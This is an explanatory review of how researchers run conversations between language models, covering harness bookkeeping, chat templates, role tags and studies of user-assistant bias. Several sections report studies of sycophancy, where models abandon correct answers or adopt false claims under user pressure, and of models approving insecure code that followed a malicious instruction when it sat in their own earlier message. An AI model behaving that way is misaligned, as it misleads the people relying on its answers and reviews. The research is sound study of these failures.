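# Simulated conversations between language models: role assignment, message passing and the bias toward agreement

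## How a conversation between language models is set up

In a simulated conversation between language models, models write the messages and no person takes part after it starts. Each participant, called an agent, is a language model with its own instructions and record of the conversation. A program called the harness builds each agent's input, calls the model and passes messages between the agents. One complete run, from first message to last, is called a rollout.

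Researchers run such conversations for different purposes. Some want better answers, so they have models debate. Each model answers the same question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. Others rely on a user simulator, a model that writes the human side of a conversation with an assistant so that developers can test the assistant without recruiting people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) used 1,856 such conversations, generated from 85 user profiles. *Momento* (2026), a test of assistants' memory across several sessions, gives its simulated user a persona, long-term goals and preferences. Safety researchers use similar setups to put a model under pressure or to observe what two copies of it do without interruption.

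Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, point to social simulation as another use, and to training, where one model plays the human while a second learns to collaborate. Their experiment paired agents to solve a maze. Each agent held a map with about half the cells hidden, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. To tell whether such a result reflects the models themselves, readers need to know what the harness did. Developers build chat models for a conversation between one user and one assistant, so the harness has to adapt a conversation between two assistants to that format.

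### From a list of messages to one text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, stresses that chat models do this too. The conversation exists only in the software around the model, as a list of messages. Each message has a text and a role tag: system for standing instructions, user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for the output of other programs. A fixed format called the chat template turns this list into the single text the model reads.

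Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* gives an example in which a customer asks for help with an order, the assistant asks for the order number and the customer supplies it. In the format used by SmolLM2, a small open model, each message consists of a special opening token, the speaker's role as an ordinary word, a line break, the text and a special closing token. After the customer's last message, the template adds another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model generates its reply from there. Without this addition, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

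Chat formats vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts instruction markers around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B puts a token naming the speaker before each message. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers. In Google's Gemma family, the assistant tag is "model" (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Because formats differ in these ways, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of what happens when the same words appear under different tags, lists the exact tokens for every model it covers.

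Some templates also insert text that nobody in the experiment wrote. If there is no system message, the SmolLM2 template adds one telling the model that it is a helpful AI assistant. With this template, researchers who want to observe an agent without instructions can't do so just by leaving out the system message.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so it reads the whole conversation again each time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells programmers to send the full history with every request and adds that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, also allows developers to send assistant messages that the assistant never generated. The application sets the role tags, and an agent's history is whatever the harness supplies, which makes a conversation between two assistants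 possible.

### Two agents, two histories

Suppose that a buyer and a seller are to haggle over a used bicycle. The simplest harness works like this:

1. It creates two histories, one per agent, and puts a system message in each. One tells its agent to buy the bicycle cheaply, the other to sell it dear.
2. It adds an opening message to the buyer's history under the user tag, since the buyer is to speak first and has nothing to answer.
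3. It applies the chat template to the buyer's history and calls the model. It then stores the reply twice, as assistant in the buyer's history and as user in the seller's.
4. It calls the model on the seller's history and stores that reply the other way round, as assistant for the seller and as user for the buyer.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the agents reach a turn limit or produce an agreed closing phrase. Davidson and colleagues used both, with a limit of 50 turns.

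After four messages the two histories look like this. Each column, read downwards, gives one agent's complete record.

| Message | Buyer's history | Seller's history |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to buy cheaply | system | not present |
| Instructions to sell dear | not present | system |
| Opener from the harness: "Please begin." | user | not present |
| 1. The buyer offers $80 | assistant | user |
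| 2. The seller asks for $120 | user | assistant |
| 3. The buyer offers $100 | assistant | user |
| 4. The seller accepts | user | assistant |

In each agent's message history, its own messages have the assistant role and its partner's have the user role. A single model can play both the buyer and the seller because they differ only in their histories.

Somebody has to supply the first message to start the loop. As the table shows, this leaves a line in the buyer's history that the seller never sees. Writing the buyer's first offer by hand would not avoid the problem, because the buyer's history would then begin with an assistant message, and Davidson and colleagues found that some providers refuse such a history. Many also refuse several assistant messages in a row, while Anthropic merges consecutive messages with the same tag into one. The usual solution is a filler message, which has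 little or no content and completes the turn. Davidson and colleagues considered its influence on the rest of the rollout unclear, and used the instructions for the maze as their first user message instead.

Small errors in this bookkeeping can be mistaken for model behaviour. For example, a harness might fail to switch the tag and store the buyer's offer as assistant in the seller's history too. Hugging Face's standard text-generation pipeline treats a final assistant message as an unfinished reply and has the model continue it, so the seller would extend the buyer's offer in the buyer's voice. Someone reading only the transcript might conclude that the seller had confused its role with the buyer's.

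### Role tags and assigned roles

"Role" has two meanings in the research literature. For OpenAI, a message's role is its source, given by a tag such as user or assistant. In a prompt from *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), the role is a character in a social scene, and a model must "advance the role's goal". Here, "role tag" means the label in the chat template, and "assigned role" means the job or character that an agent has to play, such as buyer, debater or judge.

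An agent's assigned role can differ from the tag on its messages. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's role stays the same throughout, but its messages are tagged as assistant in its own history and as user in the seller's. The assigned role is only a request in ordinary language, usually made in the system message, whereas the tag is part of the format on which the developer trained the model. The two conflict in a user simulator, because the agent is told to act as the user while its own history tags everything it writes as assistant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) looks for traces of that conflict inside the model.

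### How training gives the tags their meaning

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of raw text, and nothing in particular leads it to treat "user" as the name of somebody it should serve. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They first fine-tune the base model on example conversations in the chat format. Then, in the common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that score well. Training therefore shapes the text after the assistant marker to please mostly whoever is writing under the user tag. Anthropic describes its models as trained on alternating user and assistant turns. OpenAI says its models are designed to play only one participant in a conversation, the assistant.

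OpenAI also attaches a level of authority to each tag. A model should follow instructions in a user message unless they conflict with instructions of higher authority, such as the developer's. Assistant and tool messages have no authority. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's sentence "bring the price down to $100" therefore has some authority in the seller's history, where it is a user message, but none in the buyer's, where it is an assistant message. Quoted text has no authority either, so read literally, the document would let a harness remove the authority of a partner's sentence by putting it in quotation marks. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow these rules, so experiments are needed to find out how much the tags affect a model's behavior in practice.

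### Sycophancy

Training a model to please its user is known to make it sycophantic. Sycophancy here means agreeing with another party's stated view against the evidence or against one's own earlier judgement. Most definitions mention only the user, but this one says "another party" because a model in a simulation may be talking to a second model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have measured quite different things under this name, from accepting false claims to taking the user's side in a personal quarrel. Rates from different studies are therefore seldom directly comparable.

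The idea that language models are biased toward agreement came before most of the evidence for it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, who worried about systems that would do whatever made people happy in the short term, regardless of the consequences. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that language models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer.

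In those early tests, users mostly stated their opinions outright. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the problem appeared in more realistic use, with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet if asked. In the test most relevant to conversations between agents, the researchers asked a factual question and replied to the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, but the test has become standard.

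Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause of sycophancy in the training data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each reply was, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred. When the researchers optimised replies more strongly against a preference model, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell.

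Preference training looked like part of the explanation, but Perez and colleagues had found the agreement in large models before any such training, and the training had neither increased nor reduced it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) resolve much of this conflict in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They followed five families of open models from base model to release, 13 versions in all, and measured both how firmly a model held its answer and how far a suggestion moved it, which earlier studies had not separated.

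Take a multiple-choice question. Let *a* be the model's own answer and *x* the option that somebody suggests. The model's lead before the suggestion is

gap₀ = log p₀(*a*) − log p₀(*x*),

where p₀ is the probability the model gives each option when it sees the question alone. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this lead. The answer can change to *x* only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the alternative 0.1, its lead is about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 changes nothing visible. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 the lead is about 0.5, and the same push overturns the answer. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore be just as easily influenced as one that often does.

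When Yao and colleagues measured the two quantities separately, they found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim placed next to the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. When challenged only with "Are you sure?", the three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its own base did, at every level of firmness. Models gave up correct answers more often when the objection named an alternative. Post-trained models adopted a suggested wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they had got right when the suggestion came with the question, and on 61–100% when it came as the user's reply to their answer.

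In one control, base models were run inside the chat template and post-trained models outside it, and the template neither created nor removed the behaviour. This matters a great deal for anyone building a harness, because it shows that the tags don't make a model give way without the training behind them. The main experiments covered fairly small models, single-letter answers and two-turn exchanges, so they leave open what happens over a long conversation.

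In the two-history loop, the user who objects is another agent. Davidson and colleagues feared that this would make agents too agreeable, and that a simulation of two AI systems would in part reproduce the way an assistant treats a human customer. They inferred this from studies of human users, and whoever writes the harness can make the problem better or worse in several ways. The choice of tags determines whether a partner's message arrives as a user's request or as something else. Assigned roles can give an agent a reason to hold out, provided it stays in the role. Message passing determines how much of the conversation each agent sees, in what form, and whether anything marks the partner as another model. The harness also adds filler, such as "Please begin" or "Continue", when nobody has anything to say, and the agent will reply to it as if a user had written it.

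## How user and assistant tags change the weight of a message

A harness can store a partner's words under either the user tag or the assistant tag. To test whether this choice changes how much weight a model gives the words, researchers keep the words the same and change the tag. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*. It measures what they call user–assistant bias, the tendency to rely on user messages over assistant messages, or the reverse, when the two conflict.

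### Conflicting facts from user and assistant

Most tests of sycophancy can't isolate the effect of the tag, because the user states an opinion, the assistant has said little or nothing on the other side, and the model may have learned the answer in training. Pan and colleagues avoided this by using arbitrary assignments with no right answer. In one part of their benchmark, alternating user and assistant messages assign numbers from 0 to 100 to letters. In the other, they assign colours to objects such as chairs and cups. Each item gets one value from the user and a different one from the assistant, and in the final message the user asks for the value of one item. The test set has 2,988 such conversations.

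Nearly all the models also favoured whichever value came later. To stop this from distorting the result, the user has the last word on the item in half of the conversations and the assistant in the other half. The score is

(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant),

where N_user counts the answers that repeat the user's value and N_assistant those that repeat the assistant's. A model that always follows the user scores +1, and one that always follows the assistant scores −1. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the user's value 60 times, the assistant's 20 times and something else 20 times. Its score is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20) = 0.5. The 20 other answers drop out, which can hide a good deal: o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, gave neither value on 27% of the number questions.

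Pan and colleagues report on 52 models, but their appendix lists 50. They queried the commercial ones between April and August 2025, and newer versions have since replaced many of them. The scores below are calculated from the answer shares in the appendix.

| Model | Type | Numbers | Colours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | instruction-tuned | +0.63 | +0.86 | +0.74 |
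| GPT-4.1 | instruction-tuned | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | instruction-tuned | +0.15 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | −0.12 | +0.71 | +0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | −0.12 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | +0.53 | +0.95 | +0.74 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | +0.08 | +0.26 | +0.17 |

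GPT-4o preferred the user more strongly than any other commercial model. The paper's text also puts GPT-4.1 close to +0.8, but the answer shares show this was GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5 slightly preferred the assistant's numbers and strongly preferred the user's colours. Pan and colleagues group it with the models that have little or no bias, but its average is about the same as Claude 3 Opus's.

The effect of training is easiest to see in open models, because researchers can compare several versions of one model. Llama-3.1-8B was neutral as a base model and strongly biased toward the user after instruction tuning. A version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was much closer to neutral. Most of the other open models fit this pattern, but the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, for example, already scored +0.28. Among the commercial models, DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to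 zero although they are not reasoning models.

To see why reasoning models came out neutral, Pan and colleagues read 100 samples of reasoning from each of two such models. QwQ-32B treated the task as returning the latest value, regardless of who gave it, in 88 samples, and the distilled Llama model did so in 65. The reasoning rarely favored the user or the assistant because of their role. A neutral score can therefore come from a habit of following the latest message. The benchmark cancels out the effect of this habit by balancing the order of user and assistant messages, but ordinary conversations aren't balanced this way.

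Letters and numbers are very different from what agents discuss, so the researchers also rewrote the number questions as everyday claims, such as how many paperclips a jar contains. The open models' scores on this version correlated with their original scores at 0.71 for numbers and 0.81 for colours. The bias doesn't depend on the artificial wording, although the facts are still arbitrary.

### Training that strengthens or weakens the bias

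The comparison of released models does not identify the cause, because turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one involves several kinds of training. Pan and colleagues therefore took two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, and gave each further training of a single kind.

One set of runs used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two widely used collections of preferences, increased the bias toward the user in both models. Three collections of worked solutions to mathematical and scientific problems, two of them with no more than about a thousand examples, reduced it in both. A dataset that other researchers had designed to reduce sycophancy had only a marginal effect, which suggests that user–assistant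 bias and sycophancy overlap less than one might expect.

These results fit Yao and colleagues' finding that the chat template neither created nor removed the tendency to give way. Training determines how much weight a tag has. The results also suggest why reasoning models differ. Pan and colleagues propose that reasoning training teaches a model to use its own written reasoning as a source of information, although they did not test this explanation separately.

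They then tried to shift the bias by training seven small Llama and Qwen models for a few hundred steps, with either the user's or the assistant's value as the preferred answer. The bias moved in the intended direction. Training on letters also changed the answers about colours, and vice versa. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following hardly changed.

The same models were then given two sets of debates. In the first set, of 1,848 conversations, a user and an assistant argued for opposing philosophical positions. The second set, of 1,500, came from real debates on policy questions, such as whether to enlarge the US Supreme Court. Each conversation ended with a request for the model's own view. Models that had learned to prefer the assistant's letters or colours now sided with the user less often, and those with the opposite training sided with the user more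 often. In the philosophical debates, Llama-3.1-8B switched from favouring the user to favouring the assistant.

A preference learned from meaningless letters can thus change which side of an argument a model takes, which matters for anyone who has two agents debate. But this result concerns changes produced by training, so it doesn't establish that an untrained model's benchmark score predicts how often it will concede. The researchers also supplied both sides of every debate, so no model defended an argument it had written itself.

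### The same error under different tags

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the user tag mostly made a model more likely to accept a statement. *The Self-Correction Illusion* reports an apparently opposite effect. Models that overlooked an error in their own reasoning often rejected the same error when it appeared in a user message.

The researchers first let a model solve a problem step by step and then slipped a false step into its reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They kept the problems in which the model carried on for two turns without correcting it. Next they asked the model to audit its reasoning, to name any wrong intermediate result and to correct it. There were five conditions:

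1. The false step stays where it is, and the model receives only the audit instruction.
2. A user message repeats the false step after the word "Wait".
3. A user message repeats the false step with nothing added.
4. The false step returns as the output of a calculator tool.
5. The false step returns in a system message, inside a block labelled as memory.

The audit instruction and the false step were identical in every condition. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models under test, judged whether each reply explicitly identified the step as wrong, including its own replies. A second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of 200 replies, but on only 82.5% of those that Qwen2.5-72B had written. The researchers tested 12 combinations of nine models and three types of problem, with 30 problems per condition. In ten combinations, at least one way of repeating the claim significantly raised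 the rate of explicit correction, and the most effective way raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase remained significant in nine combinations after a correction for the number of comparisons.

For the two largest open models, the researchers also checked whether the final answer to the arithmetic problem was right.

| Where the false step reappears | Qwen2.5-72B names the error | Qwen2.5-72B final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B names the error | Llama-3.3-70B final answer right |
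|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (audit instruction only) | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| User message with "Wait" | 40% | 80% | 57% | 73% |
| User message, claim alone | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Calculator output | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Memory block | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

The models flagged the error more often, but none of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant. Even without a repeated claim, both models usually reached the right answer by working it out again without mentioning the false step. Llama-3.3-70B named the error most often with the memory block, where it also had its lowest final accuracy. The rate of flagging errors matters to a developer who wants an agent to report mistakes, but it is little evidence of whether a conversation between agents reaches better answers.

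Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, whatever the tag. To separate this effect from the tag's, the researchers put a second copy of the false step in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, which raised the rate only from 17% to 23%. Marking the claim off without a role label raised it further, to 33% with square brackets, 37% after the word "NOTE" and 40% inside a pair of neutral markup tags. The rate reached 70% with the memory block, and the researchers attribute the 30-point difference between the memory block and the neutral tags to the role tag.

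Another of their controls makes that reading doubtful. When they kept the system tag but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word, the rate fell to 30%, no higher than with brackets, so much of the gain from the memory block came from the word. The rate for the plain user message, 43%, was also barely higher than for the neutral markup. At least for this model, the meaning of the user tag may matter less than the fact that it sets the claim apart as something to answer.

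The researchers also measured how likely a model was to open its reply with an agreeing word such as "Indeed" or "Yes". For Qwen2.5-72B the probability was 0.1% when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, about 0.01% after a user message and 23% after the memory block. Yet this model rejected the claim most often after the memory block, because it tended to acknowledge the source first and then contradict the claim. Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3 did not share this pattern, so it seems specific to Qwen2.5-72B. Still, it shows that counting such openings can be a misleading way to measure agreement between agents.

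Gemma-3's chat template has no tool role, so the calculator message never reached the model, and the memory block arrived as a user message. A harness can send an agent something quite different from what its author intended, and the difference is visible only in the final text that the template produces.

### Trust and scrutiny under the user tag

Both experiments included GPT-4o. Among the commercial models that Pan and colleagues tested, it had the strongest preference for user values. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, it identified the false step in 40% of problems after the audit instruction alone and in 90% when a user message repeated the step. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no preference for the user, rose from 53% to 93%. The use of different models alone can't explain the difference between the two studies.

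A more promising explanation is that the tasks differ. Nobody can check whether a letter stands for 23 or 54, so a model has only the source and order of the messages to go by. But a model can check arithmetic, and the audit instruction tells it to look for an error. On this view, the user tag makes a claim more prominent, and the task determines whether the model adopts or examines it.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* tested Qwen2.5-72B on problems it had already solved correctly, this time with a false claim inserted. The model adopted the claim in 83% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from a user, a tool or a memory block. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised adoption to 70%. The claim and its label were unchanged, so an instruction can lead a model to accept a claim it would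 otherwise reject. The paper tested this instruction only with the memory block, not with the user tag.

Models can follow a wrong suggestion even when they are able to check it. Those that Yao and colleagues tested gave up correct answers when a user suggested wrong ones. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found something similar with navigation. They asked models to reach the most valuable point on a map and sometimes supplied a route to a less valuable one. In one version the prompt listed every connection and reward, so a model could work out that the route was bad. Command A still reached the target in 100 of 192 attempts with the misleading route, compared with 136 without it. For GPT-4.1-mini the figures were 127 and 153.

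That loss came from the maps where the bad route started in a different direction from the good one. When the two routes shared their first steps, the advice helped slightly. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly ran out of space before completing a move, so its results are weak evidence either way.

A model thus has to do the checking, and it seems more likely to do so when told to. Other differences between the studies may also help explain their results. Pan and colleagues placed the assistant's value in a finished earlier message, whereas the false step was in reasoning still under way, which a model may continue without treating it as a claim. One study also recorded which value a model returned, while the other recorded whether it explicitly criticised a step. The reconciliation is therefore plausible but unproven. A direct test would give the same models both arbitrary and checkable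 claims, under both tags, with and without an audit instruction.

### Naming the author in plain text

A harness can also state in words who wrote a message, such as "this is your earlier answer" or "another assistant suggested this". Such a sentence is much easier to change than the tag, but the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't have the same effect.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tags directly by having models rate the risk or correctness of code and other actions, presented in different ways. Models often rated work as safer or more correct when it was in an earlier assistant message than when it was in a user message. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction when it was in an assistant message. Naming the author in the text made little difference. Each model's average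 ratings of insecure code usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, to another model or to nobody.

The leniency was strongest toward work that the rating model had produced itself, and it often disappeared when the assistant message contained another model's code. The tag therefore explains only part of the leniency, and a test that uses another model's text may miss the effect. These results also don't show whether an agent would defend the same work against an objection, because the experiments measured only ratings.

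Satla and Nagaraj measured ratings and corrections separately. They showed models the same proposed answer and either attributed it to the model itself, attributed it to another assistant, or gave no author. Across 40 model versions, models rated the answer an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another assistant's (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). Compared with giving no author, the "own" label raised the rating slightly and the "other" label lowered it slightly, though the second difference could be due to chance.

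The small preference had no visible effect on correction. All 34 versions in the matched comparison corrected every wrong answer under both labels, but this is weak evidence because the errors were too easy to spot for any difference to appear. Satla and Nagaraj therefore also used 60 public reasoning questions on which models did make mistakes. When the proposed answer was wrong, the first group of 18 versions differed in accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points between the "own" and "other" labels. The "own" label lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with anonymous answers. Across the three groups of models, they found no consistent penalty.

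Plain labels seem to have more influence when a question has no right answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas, along with a position that differed from each model's usual one. The prompt presented this position as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. The models moved more toward positions labeled as their own. Pan and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4o and other instruction-tuned models, which preferred the user's values, although neither task had a right answer. A line such as "your previous answer was 6" may work as a request to be consistent in a way that an old assistant message does not. Whatever the reason, researchers can't assume that swapping tags would have the same effect as swapping labels in the text.

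Labels in the text can also have a large effect when they say how reliable a source is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which are newer commercial models than those in the other studies. They added a false claim to questions the models could answer and varied its supposed source. "I believe the answer is B" influenced the models more than a report that a friend had chosen B, but less than the same answer from a professor or a textbook. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

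The same experiment compared a real tool message that returned the false answer with a user message that only reported that a tool had returned it. For most of the models, the user's report was nearly as persuasive as the tool message. At least for tools, the description of the evidence mattered more than the tag on the message.

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether models agree in order to please the person who reads the reply. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and confirmed that the models understood the difference. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, so models seem to defer to a user message even when the user won't see the answer. Claude Opus 5, the most resistant model, adopted the user's suggestion on 21% of questions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestions came from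 a credible source, Opus 5 adopted only 27% of them, though half were correct, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. An agent that resists its partner may therefore also ignore good evidence.

### How models recognise their own messages

A tag can affect how a model treats its own words only if the model represents the difference between tags. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for this representation in 25 open models from 14 developers. The researchers placed each of 150 neutral descriptions in an assistant, a user and a system message in turn. They tested whether a model recognises the tag that marks a message as its own, so the model did not need to have written the text.

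They compared the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, while it processed the three versions. Let D_US be the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS the distances from the assistant version to each of them. The measure is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2).

If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from both, R_A is 0.25. A low value means the assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system versions. They counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if R_A was the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the held-out texts.

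Thirteen of the 25 models had such a mark beyond the first third of their layers. For the other twelve, the test shows only that the assistant version did not stand out from both of the other versions, so those models may still treat user and assistant messages differently.

Li and colleagues then asked each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message. Seven models recognised their own messages, including Qwen3.8-27B and both sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven had the internal mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability of such an overlap would be 0.004.

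The researchers edited the mark in six of the seven models to test whether recognition depends on it. They replaced a small part of the internal states for an assistant message with the values from the user version of the same text. The models stopped identifying the message as theirs. The opposite edit made them claim a user's message as their own, though the effect was slight in some models. Random edits of the same size had much less effect, and the models still answered questions about the content correctly.

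The mark can also determine which part a model plays. In a number-guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the message had the assistant tag, and make a guess if it had the user tag. The models were not asked who had written the message. Editing the mark moved the models that could play the game toward the other part. A harness that stores a partner's message under the wrong tag could have the same effect without access to the model's internals.

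Small details of the template also matter. Qwen3.8-27B's template normally adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left it out, the probability that the model would recognise its own message, in the mode without written reasoning, fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Style matters as well. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models infer a message's role more from its style than from its tag. Two copies of one model write in the same style, which may make it harder for either to tell its own words from its partner's.

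### What to expect when a partner's words arrive as user messages

In the two-history loop, both agents read their partner's words as user messages, so both can have the same bias toward the other. Suppose they disagree about something arbitrary, such as the colour of the bicycle. On the benchmark of Pan and colleagues, a model with a score of *s* sides with the user in (1 + *s*)/2 of the answers that take a side. GPT-4o's average score of 0.78 gives 89%. If that figure carried over to a conversation, whichever agent spoke next would end the disagreement by adopting its partner's colour 89% of the time.

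The result would be different if both agents revised their answers at the same time, as they do in some debates. If they chose independently, both would switch in about 79% of cases (0.89 × 0.89) and would still disagree, having exchanged colours. They would agree in only about 20% of cases, when just one of them switched. The same strong user bias can therefore produce quick agreement when agents revise in turn and continued disagreement when they revise simultaneously.

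Reasoning models with a neutral score can also give way to their partners. When agents take turns, the latest message an agent reads is always its partner's, so a model that follows the latest value will adopt its partner's value. A researcher can't tell from a transcript whether the tag or the order caused this. To find out, they would have to swap the tags while keeping the messages in the same order.

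If an agent can check a claim and is told to look for errors, it should point out a mistake more readily in its partner's message than in its own reasoning. This is a reason to have a second agent review work, even if it is a copy of the first. The findings of Yao and colleagues suggest that, without such an instruction, the agent may drop a correct answer because its partner objects. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, report that debating agents follow a peer uncritically far more often than they stubbornly keep their own answers. They propose removing every marker that identifies which answers are an agent's own.

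Adding a line such as "another model wrote this" will probably change less than researchers hope. It had little effect on ratings in work by Khullar and colleagues and by Satla and Nagaraj. Telling an agent that no person will see its reply may not help much either, judging by the private grader in Shapira and colleagues' work. A statement about how often the partner is right should have more influence. These are extrapolations from short tests with prepared messages, whereas agents in a long rollout respond to text they have partly shaped themselves.

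Anyone who tests the effect of user and assistant tags by swapping them should also repeat some runs with nothing changed. When Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the options of 50 questions, GPT-4o changed 11 of its answers, though it still got 39 right. It also changed four answers when they sent the identical prompt again.

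## What happens when an assistant model plays the user

A model that simulates a user has to write the kind of message it normally answers. Most developers build their simulators from an ordinary assistant model, so the quality of their tests depends on how well a model trained to help users can imitate one.

### Two ways to write the user's messages

The usual method is to tell an assistant model to act as a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, told models that they were human users with a given goal, that users "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort", and that they should not reveal everything at the start. A model prompted this way still writes under the assistant tag. The alternative is to end the input with the marker that opens a user message, so that the model writes under the user tag.

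Suppose a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle, and the simulator has to write the customer's second message. The inputs look like this:

| Part of the input | Assistant model told to act as the customer | Model writing under the user tag |
|---|---|---|
| Opening text | Instruction to play a customer who wants a refund | Short statement of the customer's goal |
| The customer reports a broken kettle | assistant | user |
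| The shop asks for the order number | user | assistant |
| Marker after which the model writes | assistant | user |

The tag conflicts with the assigned role in the middle column and matches it in the right-hand column. An assistant model can also write under the user tag, although it was trained mostly to write under the assistant tag.

### What assistant models write under the user tag

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested whether assistant models anticipate how people react to their answers by having them write the next user message. Eleven open models first answered mathematics and science questions or followed written instructions. The researchers then used modified chat templates to add the marker for a user message and let the model continue from there, without instructing it to act as a user. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, decided whether the new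 message reacted to anything specific in the conversation, and it agreed with human raters in 90.5% of cases.

When the models always chose the most likely next token, they almost never reacted, when playing the user, to their own answers to school mathematics problems. Across eight Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on these problems rose with size from 41.6% to 96.8%, but none followed up more than 1% of the time. Over all the datasets, 78.5% of the Qwen models' messages repeated the original question. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly restated or continued the answer (70.2%), and GLM-4.7 most often wrote planning notes (43%). A low follow-up rate is not surprising in itself, because a person with a correct answer may have nothing to add, but a person would not ask the same question again.

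The models have some ability to follow up. When the researchers let them sample less likely tokens, Qwen3.5-27B followed up on 22% of the mathematics problems instead of none, while gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1%. When they cut off the end of the answer, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer." On real conversations, most of them about health, the overall rate was 18.5%. The models are therefore probably better at this in ordinary conversation than their results on exam questions suggest.

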